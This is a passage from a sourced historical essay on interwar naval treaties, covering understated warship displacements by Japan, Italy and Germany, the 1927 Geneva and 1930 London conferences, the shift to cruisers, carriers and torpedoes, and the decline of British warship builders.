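Japan, Italy and Germany all built warships heavier than they admitted, usually by 13 to 23 per cent. The United States built two aircraft carriers 9 per cent over the weight limit but argued openly that the treaty allowed it. France openly began more battleships than its allowance covered. No power secretly built an extra battleship while the caps applied.

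The cases fall into four groups: false declarations of weight, disputed readings of the treaties, lawful use of gaps in them, and preparations to exceed the limits later. The table gives standard displacement in English tons. For the *Myōkō*, *Takao* and *Nelson* classes, it uses the treaty ceiling as the declared weight.

| Ships | Kind of case | Declared | Actual | Excess | What rivals knew at the time |
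|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: *Myōkō* class cruisers | False declaration | 10,000 | 11,633 | 16% | Guns and size, but not weight |
| Japan: *Takao* class cruisers | False declaration | 10,000 | 11,350 | 14% | Guns and size, but not weight |
| Japan: *Mogami* class cruisers | False declaration and preparation | 8,500 | about 11,000 | 29% | Britain's chief naval constructor disbelieved the figure in 1935 |
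| Japan: carrier *Ryūjō* | Lawful gap | 8,000 | 7,900 | None | The 1930 treaty closed the gap during construction |
| Italy: *Zara* class cruisers | False declaration | 10,000 | 11,326 to 11,712 | 13–17% | British dockyard staff found the excess in 1936 |
| Italy: *Littorio* and *Vittorio Veneto* | False declaration | 35,000 | about 41,350 | 18% | Italy's official figure; neither ship was complete before 1940 |
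| Germany: *Deutschland* | False declaration | 10,000 | about 10,600 | 6% | Guns and size, but not weight |
| Germany: *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* | False declaration | 26,000 | about 32,000 | 23% | Germany's official figure |
| Germany: *Bismarck* | False declaration | 35,000 | 41,673 | 19% | Some British intelligence officers doubted the figure by early 1937 |
| United States: *Lexington* and *Saratoga* | Disputed reading | 33,000 | 36,000 | 9% | American lists mentioned the extra allowance |
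| Britain: *Nelson* and *Rodney* | Lawful gap | 35,000 | about 34,000 | None | The exclusion was in the treaty's text |

### Japan's cruisers

Japanese designers tried to fit too much into 10,000 tons. Each *Myōkō* had ten 8-inch guns, twelve torpedo tubes, four inches of side armour and a speed of more than 35 knots. No other navy had a cruiser with heavier armament. The ships came out about 1,600 tons over the limit, probably by mistake, since the extra weight made them handle worse at sea and cut their range from 8,000 nautical miles to 7,000. The *Takao* class was designed to weigh 9,850 tons and came out 1,500 tons heavier. Many of its components weighed more than the designers had expected, but the full cause remains unclear.

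A design error became a false declaration when the navy knew a finished ship's actual weight and did not disclose it. Japan did not have to report the displacement of the *Myōkō* class, completed in 1928 and 1929, but by the time it completed the *Takao* class in 1932, it had to report the displacement of each new cruiser.

Japan understated the weight of its *Mogami*-class cruisers from the start. The London treaty limited Japan's light cruisers, those with guns of up to 6.1 inches, to a total of 100,450 tons, so understating each ship's weight left room to build more. Japan declared 8,500 tons for each *Mogami*, although its designers were working to 9,500. The ships actually weighed about 11,000 tons each, so the four of them used about 44,000 tons of the allowance instead of the declared 34,000. The difference was about a tenth of Japan's light cruiser allowance.

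When British naval intelligence showed the declared figure to the Royal Navy's chief constructor in 1935, he said the Japanese "must be building their ships out of cardboard or lying". The declared figure was too low, and the hulls had to be very light to carry so much. Welds in them cracked when the Japanese navy tested the guns.

### The *Tomozuru* and the Fourth Fleet

Overloading can make a ship capsize. When a ship leans, the water pushes up harder on its lower side and turns it upright again. For small angles, the strength of this effect is roughly

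W × GM × sin θ

where W is the ship's weight and θ the angle of lean. GM, the metacentric height, is the distance from the ship's centre of gravity up to a point that depends on the shape of its hull. Heavy guns high on a ship raise the centre of gravity and shrink GM. If GM falls to zero, nothing pushes the ship back.

The *Tomozuru* was a torpedo boat of 535 tons. The London treaty did not limit surface warships of 600 tons or less, so Japan gave these boats the weapons of a destroyer twice their size. The designers saved weight in the hull but could do little about the guns on deck, which left the boats top-heavy. After launching the first of the class, the navy noticed the problem and added bulges to the sides of the hull for stability, and its examiners were satisfied with the trials that followed.

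On 12 March 1934, sixteen days after its completion, the *Tomozuru* left Sasebo at night for a torpedo exercise. The cruiser leading the exercise ordered it home because of the weather, and its lights disappeared less than an hour later. An aircraft found the capsized hull that afternoon. About 100 of the 113 crew died. The boat was carrying a full load of ammunition but little of the fuel and water that would have added weight low in the hull, so it was less stable than on its trials.

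The navy then checked the stability of all its ships and found problems in the *Ryūjō*, the *Mogami* class and several classes of destroyer. It raised and rebuilt the *Tomozuru* with smaller guns and half as many torpedo tubes.

Eighteen months later, another accident exposed weak hulls. The Fourth Fleet, a temporary force playing the enemy in manoeuvres, sailed into a typhoon on 26 September 1935. Large waves bend a hull back and forth by lifting first its middle and then its ends. Extra load increases the strain, and thin plating is less able to bear it. Fifty-four men died in the typhoon, whose waves tore the bows off two destroyers, the *Hatsuyuki* and the *Yūgiri*, and damaged many other ships, including the *Mogami*.

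Repairs made the ships heavier still. The *Mogami* and the *Mikuma* gained bulges, reached 11,200 tons and lost 2 knots of speed. Some of Japan's excess tonnage therefore went into correcting its designs and gave it no advantage over rivals. Japan did not complete the other two ships of the class until October 1937, more than two years after the first pair.

### Italy's cruisers and battleships

Italian admirals knowingly broke the cruiser limit. They wanted a ship with eight 8-inch guns, side armour 7.9 inches thick and a speed of 32 knots, but their designers found that they could not build it within 10,000 tons. The admirals agreed to exceed the limit but told the designers to save weight where they could. The *Zara* class therefore had 5.9 inches of armour, no torpedo tubes and two propellers instead of the four on earlier Italian cruisers. Even so, the lightest of the four ships was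 more than 1,300 tons over the limit.

Britain found out by chance in 1936, when an explosion of aviation fuel damaged one of the four, the *Gorizia*, and it put into the British base at Gibraltar for repairs. Dockyard inspectors there discovered that it was far above the limit. The actual excess was 17 per cent, and the 1922 treaty bound Italy until the end of that year.

Italy made fuller use of the same method with its first two new battleships, the *Littorio* and the *Vittorio Veneto*. The London treaty let France and Italy each begin 70,000 tons of new battleships before the end of 1936. Italy declared the two ships at 35,000 tons each, which used exactly its full allowance, but their true total was nearly 83,000 tons.

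### Germany's changing limits

Germany never joined the 1922 treaty. When Germany began building the *Deutschland* in 1929, the Treaty of Versailles limited its new armoured ships to 10,000 tons. The *Deutschland* exceeded this limit by only about 600 tons, but its 11-inch guns outranged those of any treaty cruiser.

Germany planned the *Scharnhorst* and the *Gneisenau* while Versailles still applied and began building them shortly before it signed a naval agreement with Britain in June 1935. Admiral Erich Raeder, who had commanded the navy, testified at his trial in Nuremberg that Hitler at first approved only 18,000 to 19,000 tons because he did not want to disturb the talks with Britain, according to testimony reproduced by the Battleship Bismarck Website. The navy knew that a third gun turret would bring the ships to 25,000 or 26,000 tons. Raeder said Germany kept quiet about the designs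 because it was customary to announce new ones as late as possible. It is hard to believe that this was the only reason, since even 18,000 tons was well above the Versailles limit.

The 1935 agreement bound Germany to the treaty system's limits on individual ships, so the *Bismarck*, begun in July 1936, could not lawfully exceed 35,000 tons. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, reports that Germany told Britain that month that the ship would displace 35,000 tons, with a beam of 118 feet and a draught of 26 feet. The beam was correct, but NavWeaps' *I. The Ship* gives a standard displacement of 41,673 tons and a draught of 28.5 feet.

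The false draught hid most of the extra weight. NavWeaps' figures for displacement and draught imply that each foot of draught added about 1,800 tons. With its true length and beam but a draught of only 26 feet, the *Bismarck* would have weighed about 37,000 tons, so the undeclared two and a half feet account for roughly two-thirds of the excess.

Britain's chief naval constructor noticed that the ship was unusually broad and shallow. According to Weapons and Warfare, he took this as a sign that Germany meant to use it in the Baltic against the Soviet Union. The website also says that Raeder had ordered a standard displacement of 45,000 tons, but this probably confuses standard displacement with design displacement, which is higher and which NavWeaps lists as 45,202 tons.

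Press reports repeated the false weight well into the war. *Third Launched?*, a cable from Copenhagen in January 1940, put the *Bismarck* and its sister ship *Tirpitz* at 35,000 tons each. It also reported the probable launch of a third ship of the class, which Germany never built. After the British sank the *Bismarck* in May 1941, the Daily Express (1941) quoted a naval officer who had watched the sinking and thought the ship was nearer 50,000 tons. That was too high for standard displacement but almost exactly the ship's fully loaded weight. In August 1942 an American identification sheet, the Division of Naval Intelligence's *Tirpitz* (1942), listed that ship at 41,500 tons standard.

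### Disputed readings

The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* each displaced about 36,000 tons, above the 33,000-ton limit for converted battlecruisers. The navy argued that the conversions counted as rebuilding, which would entitle them to the 3,000 tons of extra protection the treaty allowed for old ships. This was a strained reading, because the treaty already gave conversions a higher limit than other carriers. But American lists showed the ships at 33,000 tons each with a note that this excluded the allowance, so other governments could see the claim and object to it.

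Britain did object to another American reading of the treaty, under which the United States altered the guns of its *Nevada*-class battleships to point higher and so fire further. Britain argued that this broke the ban on changing the main guns of old ships, but the Americans went ahead.

France's breach was much larger in tonnage. It had already begun the *Dunkerque* and the *Strasbourg*, battleships of about 26,500 tons each. When it laid down the *Richelieu* in 1935, its new construction rose to about 88,000 tons, above the 70,000 allowed. In December 1936, less than three weeks before the limit expired, it added the *Jean Bart* and reached about 123,000 tons. Britain protested, and the French government replied that Britain had itself set aside the naval terms of Versailles by making a separate agreement with Germany.

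### Lawful gaps and ships in waiting

British designers gave the *Nelson* and the *Rodney* stronger protection against torpedoes without breaking the rules. Layers of liquid inside a hull absorb the shock of a torpedo, but they are heavy. Standard displacement excluded boiler water, so the designers made the water in these layers available to the boilers as a reserve supply. It then did not count towards each ship's 35,000 tons.

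Japan used the definition of an aircraft carrier in a similar way. The 1922 treaty's cap covered only carriers above 10,000 tons, so in November 1929 Japan began building the *Ryūjō*, a smaller ship that could carry 48 aircraft. The London treaty brought small carriers under the cap five months later, before the *Ryūjō* was finished, and Japan built no more like it. After the *Tomozuru* disaster the navy had to alter the ship, and by 1936 its standard displacement was about 10,400 tons.

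Other Japanese ships followed the rules on paper but were designed to be converted later. The *Mogami* cruisers had fifteen 6.1-inch guns in five triple turrets, which made them light cruisers under the London treaty. Their designers had planned the turrets so that the navy could replace them with twin 8-inch ones, which it did from 1939, when Japan was no longer bound by any naval treaty.

The navy also designed some support ships for conversion into carriers. The treaties barred such preparations in merchant ships but not in naval auxiliaries. Japan completed the submarine tender *Taigei* in 1934 and began converting it in December 1941. The work took almost a year, so the ship, renamed *Ryūhō*, missed the Battle of Midway. Two similar conversions, the *Zuihō* and the *Shōhō*, were ready sooner.

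### Did Japan fortify its mandated islands?

American officers suspected from the early 1920s that Japan was building secret bases in the Marianas, Carolines and Marshalls, the former German islands it governed under a League of Nations mandate. A US Marine officer, Earl Ellis, died in Palau in 1923 while spying on the islands. Japan discouraged foreign visitors, which increased the suspicion and made it harder to check.

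The naval treaty's freeze on bases did not cover the Pacific islands that Japan held under a League of Nations mandate, although the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) states that it did. Early fortification of these islands would therefore have broken Japan's promise to the League rather than its naval limits.

Postwar research gives little support to the early charge that Japan fortified the islands in the 1920s or early 1930s. *Nan'yō* (1988), by the historian Mark Peattie, found no convincing evidence for it. During the 1930s Japan built harbours and airfields that had civilian uses but could also serve a fleet. Heavy military construction began only at the end of the decade, after the naval treaties had lapsed. Japanese officials destroyed many records in 1945, so nobody can rule out small earlier fortifications, but American forces would probably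 have found traces of large ones when they captured the islands.

### Why were there so few protests?

Governments that suspected a ship was overweight usually had no measurement they could publish. A public accusation could also expose a spy or an informant. The *Gorizia* gave Britain better evidence, but only months before the 1922 treaty expired. Japan had already given notice that it would leave the treaty by the time the British constructor dismissed the figure for the *Mogami* in 1935.

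Britain also wanted its agreement with Germany to last. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, British interest in the agreement came directly from the Admiralty, which wanted firm information about German construction and hoped to prevent a race in ship numbers. Accusing Germany of lying about the *Bismarck* would have put both aims at risk.

None of the treaties set a penalty for cheating, so a power that proved a breach could only complain, leave or build more ships itself. In 1935 and 1936, the United States could not credibly threaten to build more because its fleet was below the treaty limits and, as the Agency notes, American opinion made rearmament difficult even without a treaty. Britain's protests over American guns and French battleships had no effect, even though both countries had acted openly.

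### Did the cheating change the balance?

Japan gained most in cruisers. Its *Myōkō*, *Takao* and *Mogami* classes together exceeded their declared weights by about 22,000 tons. The London treaty allowed Japan roughly 220,000 tons of cruisers, counting its twelve heavy ones at 10,000 tons each. The hidden tonnage raised its strength from about 68 per cent of the American cruiser allowance to 75 per cent. That gain of about seven points is larger than the five Hughes may have saved at Washington, but tonnage overstates it, since bulges and stronger hulls added weight without adding guns.

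Extra weight could still matter in a fight between two cruisers. The American *Pensacola*, at 9,100 tons, was 900 tons under the limit and had side armour of 2.5 to 4 inches, while the *Zara* had 5.9 inches. The thicker armour did not save the *Zara* or two of its sister ships, which sank after three British battleships caught them at night at the Battle of Cape Matapan in March 1941.

Naval Gazing argues that the limits were useful even when countries cheated, because it was better to face a cruiser declared at 10,000 tons that actually displaced 12,000 than a 20,000-ton cruiser with 10-inch guns. This argument is convincing for the size of individual ships, since countries that cheated had to stay close enough to the declared figures to be believed. Nobody tried to pass off a 50,000-ton battleship as a 35,000-ton one.

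The argument applies less well to Japan's preparations for the end of the treaties. The London treaty allowed Japan twelve cruisers with 8-inch guns and the United States eighteen. After the limits lapsed, Japan rearmed its four *Mogami*-class cruisers with 8-inch guns and completed two more cruisers, the *Tone* and the *Chikuma*, with guns of the same size, which gave it eighteen as well.

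## Where did the competition go once battleships were capped?

Navies moved their effort into ships and weapons that the 1922 treaty capped loosely or not at all. In the 1920s this mainly meant large cruisers. The United States, Britain and Japan failed to agree on a cruiser limit at Geneva in 1927 and settled on one in London in 1930. The American and Japanese navies also turned unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers, and Japan developed better torpedoes and long-range bombers. The new competition was much smaller in tonnage than the battleship race, but some of its weapons mattered more than battleships in the Pacific war.

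### The treaty cruiser

A cruiser was a fast, lightly armoured warship that scouted for the battle fleet and attacked or protected merchant ships. Cruisers had normally displaced 6,000 to 7,500 tons, and British and American ones usually carried 6-inch guns, according to *Peace And Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994), a history of the naval talks after 1922. The 1922 ceiling of 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns was therefore well above the usual size. Naval Gazing traces it to Britain's *Hawkins* class, ships of 9,750 tons with 7.5-inch guns, designed to hunt German raiders. American officers had admired the *Hawkins* design during the war, and in 1920 one of them proposed building ten cruisers of 10,000 tons. The ceiling suited both navies because the British already had such ships and the Americans wanted them.

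The largest cruiser the treaty allowed, 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, soon became the standard. The treaty did not cap a navy's total cruiser tonnage, so a navy that built smaller cruisers was not allowed any more of them, and those ships might have to fight bigger ones. An 8-inch shell weighed about 250 pounds and a 6-inch shell about 100. The 6-inch gun fired faster because sailors could load it by hand, but most American admirals thought this did not make up for the lighter shell. Rear Admiral Andrew Long, of the General Board that advised the US Navy on ship design, wrote in 1928 that if a 6-inch cruiser met an 8-inch one of the same tonnage, "its chances of victory would be zero".

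American officers also wanted large hulls because the United States had few Pacific bases and the base freeze kept it from building more. The General Board asked for a range of 10,000 miles and a speed of 35 knots. British officers were less enthusiastic. Their new 8-inch guns performed badly, and in 1926 the Admiralty official in charge of ship construction suggested going back to 7 or 7.5 inches. But the Admiralty did not want American and Japanese cruisers to outclass its own.

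By the end of 1929 Britain and Australia had begun 15 of these 8-inch "treaty cruisers", including some smaller than 10,000 tons. Japan had begun 12, the United States 8, France 6 and Italy 4. The American navy had commissioned no cruisers between 1908 and 1923, and Congress was slow to pay for new ones.

The competition also moved into submarines. According to the publisher Pen & Sword's summary of *Warships After London*, France and Japan in particular used the uncapped classes to make up for their smaller battle fleets, and navies designed many of the new submarines for long range and high surface speed.

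### Geneva, 1927

In February 1927 President Coolidge invited the other four powers to extend the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy declined, preferring to discuss land, sea and air forces together in the League of Nations talks. The United States, Britain and Japan met in Geneva from 20 June to 4 August. Hugh Gibson, the ambassador to Belgium, led the American delegation. William Bridgeman, the First Lord of the Admiralty, and Robert Cecil led the British delegation, and Admiral Saitō Makoto led the Japanese.

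None of them had shown the others a plan beforehand. Admiral Beatty thought that the Americans had "scored tremendously at Washington" by surprising everyone, and he wanted Britain to have the same advantage. The three opening proposals did not even limit the same thing:

- **United States:** a cap on total cruiser tonnage, at 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for itself and Britain and 150,000 to 180,000 for Japan.
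- **Britain:** the 5:5:3 ratio for 8-inch cruisers only. Later cruisers would have 6-inch guns and displace no more than 7,500 tons, with no cap on their total.
- **Japan:** no increase over the ships that each navy had already built or authorised.

The British then disclosed that they needed 70 cruisers totalling about 608,000 tons, twice the top of the American range. Fifteen would be heavy cruisers with 8-inch guns and 55 would be light cruisers with 6-inch guns. Admiral Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet at Jutland, told the conference that a fleet needed five cruisers for every three capital ships, so Britain's fifteen capital ships would need 25. That left 45 to protect trade, of which about 12 would be refitting or refuelling at any time. The remaining 33 had to cover 80,000 miles of sea routes, or one cruiser for every 2,500 miles. But Jellicoe admitted that the navy had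 no means of keeping commerce raiders out of ports beyond the Mediterranean. Fanning points out that this undermined his case, since it implied that no number of cruisers would be enough to protect trade.

On 5 July the Americans announced that they would not consider a total above 400,000 tons. Under that limit, Britain could have had 15 heavy cruisers totaling 150,000 tons and, with the remaining 250,000, 33 light cruisers of 7,500 tons each. That made 48 cruisers, 22 fewer than Britain wanted, because it preferred many small cruisers and the Americans preferred a few large ones. The British proposal to cap only heavy cruisers was just as awkward for the Americans, since it would have restricted the large ships they wanted and left Britain free to build any number of small ones.

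The choice of gun also mattered because a large merchant ship could carry 6-inch guns but not 8-inch ones, and Britain had the largest merchant fleet. A *New York Times* correspondent described the British preference for 6-inch cruisers as a trick to protect armed merchant ships.

The two governments also disagreed about what equality meant. Bridgeman told the Americans early on that Britain accepted parity in cruisers. Winston Churchill, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, objected to putting parity in a treaty. He thought the Americans wanted equality for prestige and would probably not build up to it if Britain built slowly. The Cabinet sided with him and withdrew the offer for light cruisers. In Parliament the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, said the Americans could have whatever parity their needs required, implying that those needs were small.

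The delegates had little trouble with smaller ships, and by 8 July their experts had agreed on maximum sizes, guns and ages for destroyers and submarines. On 17 July the British and Japanese offered a compromise on cruisers. The United States and Britain would each be allowed 500,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers combined, including 12 heavy cruisers, and Japan would be allowed 325,000 tons, including 8. The American delegation advised Washington to reject the offer. It objected to the 6-inch gun limit on other cruisers, the larger Japanese share, and a clause that let each navy keep some old ships, because the British and Japanese ones were newer than the American ones. Rear Admiral Frank Schofield, the delegation's most influential technical adviser, told a colleague that "we could quite well afford to break up the conference". The British Cabinet had called its delegates home and also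 refused to give up the 6-inch limit. The conference ended without a treaty, and Cecil resigned from the British government in protest.

American shipbuilders had paid a lobbyist, William Shearer, to go to Geneva, where he fed journalists anti-British material. The affair caused a scandal in 1929, but Fanning concludes that Shearer made little difference and puts more weight on the two leaders. Coolidge telegraphed "Let blame fall where may", and the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, took little interest. *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference*, a later study, reports that the governments themselves blamed the technical experts and decided to confine them to advising next time.

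The American position was also weaker than in 1921, when Hughes could offer to scrap fifteen ships under construction in return for British and Japanese cuts. Gibson was asking Britain to give up its lead in cruisers when the United States had hardly begun to build them.

### A yardstick for cruisers

Hall (1982), in an Oxford thesis on the naval treaties, dates the lowest point in Anglo-American relations to the failure of the Geneva conference and the Anglo-French plan that followed. In 1928 Britain and France proposed to limit heavy cruisers and large submarines but leave light cruisers uncapped. Admiral Hilary Jones, who had been at Geneva, saw that this would only move competition into the uncapped ships, and wrote that "we must not close the spigot and leave the bunghole open". The United States rejected the plan, and in February 1929 Congress authorised fifteen heavy cruisers and an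 aircraft carrier.

Herbert Hoover took office in Washington that spring, and Ramsay MacDonald in London. Both wanted an agreement and kept the admirals out of the negotiations. In April Gibson proposed a "yardstick", a formula that would convert tonnage, gun calibre and perhaps speed into a single measure of a ship's strength. Each navy could then build the cruisers it preferred, up to the same total strength.

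Nobody could agree on the formula for comparing cruisers. MacDonald thought one large cruiser was worth anything from two and a half to four and a half small ones. The General Board said it was impossible to compare one class of ship with another. By February 1930 both governments had given up on it and were bargaining over numbers. Britain had come down from 70 cruisers to 50, and the United States from 21 heavy cruisers to 18. Hoover's naval adviser, Admiral William Pratt, made the American concession easier by supporting a new, faster-firing 6-inch gun, although most of his fellow officers disagreed. The Depression had also given every treasury a stronger reason to settle.

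### The London treaty of 1930

The treaty divided cruisers at a gun calibre of 6.1 inches and gave the three navies these limits, in tons, for the end of 1936:

| Class | United States | British Empire | Japan | Japan as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 180,000 (18 ships) | 146,800 (15 ships) | 108,400 (12 ships) | 60% |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
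| Destroyers | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | 70% |
| Submarines | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |
| Total | 526,200 | 541,700 | 367,050 | 69.8% |

Britain and the United States each got more of the type of cruiser it preferred. Japan came very close to the 70 per cent of American tonnage it had wanted since 1921, except in heavy cruisers, where the treaty reduced the shortfall by delaying American ships. Article 18, in NavWeaps' text, barred the United States from completing its sixteenth heavy cruiser before 1936, its seventeenth before 1937 and its eighteenth before 1938. While the treaty lasted, Japan would have 68 to 72 per cent of the planned American tonnage in heavy cruisers. The terms still set off a political crisis in Tokyo.

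Article 18 also let the United States trade heavy cruisers for light ones. For each of its last three heavy cruisers that it gave up, it could build 15,166 tons of light cruisers. If it gave up all three, it would have 15 heavy cruisers, as many as Britain, and a cruiser total of 338,998 tons, compared with Britain's 339,000. The negotiators had not found a general formula for comparing cruisers, but they had agreed on a ratio for these three ships, about one and a half tons of light cruiser for each ton of heavy.

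The treaty also extended the building holiday for capital ships to the end of 1936, with an exception for tonnage that France and Italy had not yet used. The United States gave up three more old battleships, Britain five and Japan one, although each could keep one disarmed ship for training. That left the United States and Britain with 15 capital ships each and Japan with 9. The American and British fleets would otherwise not have reached this balance until 1936.

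France and Italy signed the treaty but did not accept the limits in the table. Italy demanded equality with France, which refused because it had colonies and coasts outside the Mediterranean to defend. France also asked for ten heavy cruisers and wanted a security guarantee before it would limit its fleet. Dino Grandi, the Italian foreign minister, joked that he would be shot at the first station across the border if he accepted the French terms.

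This worried Britain most, because it had to compare its fleet with continental fleets as well as the American one. Article 21, the escalator clause, therefore let any of the three navies exceed its limits if it thought that building by an outside power threatened its security. It had to tell the other two by how much and why, and they could then increase the same class in proportion. With this clause, the 1930 limits did not depend on French and Italian restraint, but a naval race in the Mediterranean could spread to the Pacific.

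### Battlecruisers into aircraft carriers

The 1922 treaty also capped aircraft carriers, but at totals far above what most navies had. The United States was allowed 135,000 tons before it had any carriers in service. Tangredi (2021), in *Sizing the Carriers*, calls this limit "a godsend" for American naval aviation. Congress had shown no interest in a carrier fleet of that size, but the navy could now argue that it had to build up to the limit to keep level with the other powers.

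The treaty also left navies with unfinished capital ships that they could convert into aircraft carriers. The United States converted two battlecruisers, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*. Japan planned to convert the battlecruisers *Akagi* and *Amagi*, but an earthquake wrecked the *Amagi* in 1923, so the navy used the battleship *Kaga* instead. All four carriers were far larger than either navy's first carrier. In a 1929 exercise, the *Saratoga* made a simulated surprise attack on the Panama Canal, and in 1932 it and the *Lexington* made one on Pearl Harbor. The *Akagi* and the *Kaga* took part in the real attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

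American officers might not have chosen such big ships. Rear Admiral William Moffett, who ran the navy's aviation bureau, wanted many small carriers. The two conversions used 66,000 tons of the American allowance, and he planned to divide the other 69,000 among five ships of 13,800 tons each. The navy built one small carrier, the *Ranger*, somewhat larger than he had planned. It later built a similar ship, the *Wasp*. The *Ranger* proved too slow and cramped for the heavier aircraft of the late 1930s, and the navy kept it out of the Pacific war. The *Lexington* and the *Saratoga* had room for the new aircraft, and their success in exercises changed officers' minds.

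Carriers would have come even without the treaty. Britain had several before 1922, and Japan was already building one. The US Navy was converting a coal ship, the *Jupiter*, so that its aviators could demonstrate their claims, according to a naval history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Design sketches reproduced by Shipscribe show that American designers had also drawn large purpose-built carriers before the treaty. The treaty probably gave the American and Japanese navies big carriers some years sooner. It did much less to advance aircraft, and carriers could not replace battleships until aircraft could carry heavy bombs and torpedoes far.

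Moffett also tried to get around the carrier cap. He proposed eight 10,000-ton "flying-deck cruisers" with guns at the front and a flight deck behind. These ships would count as cruisers. The London treaty allowed landing decks on up to a quarter of a navy's cruiser tonnage. But Congress refused the $20 million the navy requested for a trial ship, and the navy never built one.

### Torpedoes, night fighting and bombers

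Japan's admirals expected an American fleet to cross the Pacific and planned to weaken it on the way. According to Fanning, their plans in the 1920s relied on fast submarines, carrier aircraft and night torpedo attacks by destroyers. The Japanese battle fleet would then fight what was left. The 60 per cent ratio in battleships made it much more important to weaken the American fleet before that battle.

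The treaties limited how many destroyers and cruisers Japan could have but not how good their torpedoes were. In 1933 the Japanese navy adopted the Type 93, which burned its fuel in pure oxygen instead of compressed air. It could travel about 20 kilometres at nearly 50 knots, more than three times as far as the standard American destroyer torpedo at a similar speed, and it left little visible wake. Crews trained hard to use it in the dark. In August 1942 Japanese cruisers surprised an Allied force at night off Savo Island, in the Solomons, and sank four heavy cruisers without losing a ship in the battle.

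The treaties did not limit land-based aircraft. After 1930 the Japanese navy developed long-range bombers that could attack ships from island airfields, which added to its striking power without using any carrier tonnage. On 10 December 1941, such bombers flying from Indochina sank the British capital ships *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse* off Malaya.

The treaties were only part of the reason for these weapons. Japanese destroyers had opened the war with Russia in 1904 with a night torpedo attack, and a navy facing a richer opponent would have looked for cheap ways to sink battleships anyway. But the limits made the search more urgent, because Japan could not legally close the gap by building more battleships.

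### Was the race only displaced?

Krepon argues that the 1922 treaty merely "re-channeled" competition into heavy cruisers and submarines, which made the building holiday a "fiction". He is right that competition shifted, but he overstates how much. The forty-five heavy cruisers that the five navies had begun by the end of 1929 totalled at most 450,000 tons at their declared weights. The fifteen capital ships that Hughes offered to scrap would have totalled 618,000 tons, not counting the British and Japanese programmes.

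The cruiser race also slowed when money was short. After the Geneva conference failed, Britain postponed two cruisers and cancelled a third. The American navy asked for 71 new ships and got 16.

Naval Gazing doubts that the race would have been much larger without the treaties, because the American and British governments would not have paid for it. It says the limits may even have helped those navies by giving them a target to cite when they asked their treasuries for money. The American carriers fit that argument well. But if tight budgets would have stopped the battleship race anyway, the treaties deserve less credit for the smaller race that followed. Most likely, budgets kept cruiser building modest, while the treaty stopped battleships that the three navies had already begun and might well have finished.

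Tonnage is a poor measure of the fighting power that navies moved into other weapons. Torpedoes and bombers added almost nothing to the tonnage the treaty counted, yet a few of them could sink a 35,000-ton ship. The limits made the competition cheaper, but by the late 1930s the battleship ratio had become a much less reliable guide to which navy would win.

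## What did the building holiday do to shipyards and designers?

The building holiday badly damaged the British firms that made battleship armour and heavy guns, but it did much less harm to designers in any country. When Britain began building battleships again in 1937, it had enough large slipways but only one maker of heavy gun mountings, the machinery that carries, turns and loads a battleship's guns. Waiting for these mountings delayed its new ships. The industry had also suffered because merchant shipbuilding collapsed, governments cut naval budgets and some of the firms invested badly.

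### Empty order books

According to *Planning and Profits*, Miller's (2015) thesis on the British naval arms industry, naval orders held by British yards fell 94 per cent, from nearly £12 million before the Washington conference to £721,000 six months after the signing. Britain launched an average of less than 20,000 tons of warships a year from 1920 until rearmament, compared with 135,000 in the five years before the First World War. Armstrong Whitworth built the *Nelson* and Cammell Laird the *Rodney*, but private yards got only nine of the nineteen cruisers that Britain built between 1922 and 1931, and the state-owned Royal Dockyards built the rest.

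The yards could not easily switch to merchant ships. British shipbuilders had about 200 more slipways than in 1913, and the price of a typical cargo ship fell from over £250,000 in 1920 to under £60,000 in 1926. A government committee reported in 1928 that British yards could have built all the world's new ships in every year since 1921 and still had capacity left over.

Peebles (1986), in *Warshipbuilding on the Clyde, 1889-1939*, used company accounts to show why warship builders suffered more than most. At John Brown's Clydebank yard, workshops that made turbines for liners and warships could not also do the rougher, cheaper work that went into cargo ships. Rivals were quoting no more than the cost of labour and materials, and the ten orders Clydebank took between November 1922 and March 1925 fell £121,504 short of even that. The yard's margin over labour and materials was 16.7 per cent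 of the price on two cruisers ordered for Australia in 1925, compared with 3 per cent on the liner *Empress of Britain*, which was worth nearly as much as both cruisers together.

Shipyards lost skilled men when the work ran out. In November 1924 Clydebank had no heavy frames or plates to set, so it disbanded its main squad of ironworkers, and the best of them went to William Beardmore's yard nearby. By the spring of 1930, shortly before it won the order for the *Queen Mary*, Clydebank employed only 125 skilled ironworkers. Across British shipbuilding, unemployment rose from 20.6 per cent in January 1928 to 32.6 per cent that November, a year before the Depression began.

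### Mergers, closures and a cartel

The Coventry Ordnance Works, which made heavy guns and mountings, closed in 1925. Armstrong Whitworth and Vickers combined their arms and shipbuilding businesses in 1927 as Vickers-Armstrong, with Vickers holding two-thirds of the shares. The lack of naval orders had weakened Armstrong, but an investment in a Newfoundland paper mill caused its collapse. The new company mothballed Armstrong's Walker yard on the Tyne, which had built the *Nelson*.

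Beardmore's yard at Dalmuir, on the Clyde, closed for good in 1930. Its shipbuilding department had lost £526,524 in six years. The company had also borrowed heavily to expand after the war, failed to raise long-term capital in 1920, and lost money on locomotives and new diesel engines. In 1929 the Bank of England rescued the company on condition that the Bank could dispose of whatever it liked. The Bank then lent £300,000 to National Shipbuilders Security to buy Dalmuir. British shipbuilders had set up that firm to buy surplus yards and close them permanently, and funded it through a levy on themselves.

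The other warship builders stopped competing. In November 1926 they began to share out destroyer orders by rota, and fifteen firms formed the secret Warshipbuilders' Committee. Peebles believes the Admiralty helped draw up the rota. Other historians, whom Miller cites, think the Admiralty knew nothing of the arrangement until 1935. The rota helped the yards survive, though Clydebank still lost £9,537 on its first two destroyers. During rearmament the firms used the committee's control of prices to make large profits, and the Admiralty shut the committee down in 1941.

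### Paying armour makers to wait

Merchant ships did not need thick armour, so armour plants had little use beyond supplying warships. *Continuity and Change in the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1919-1930*, a study of firms in the main armour-making city, describes the 1920s as especially hard for them.

 

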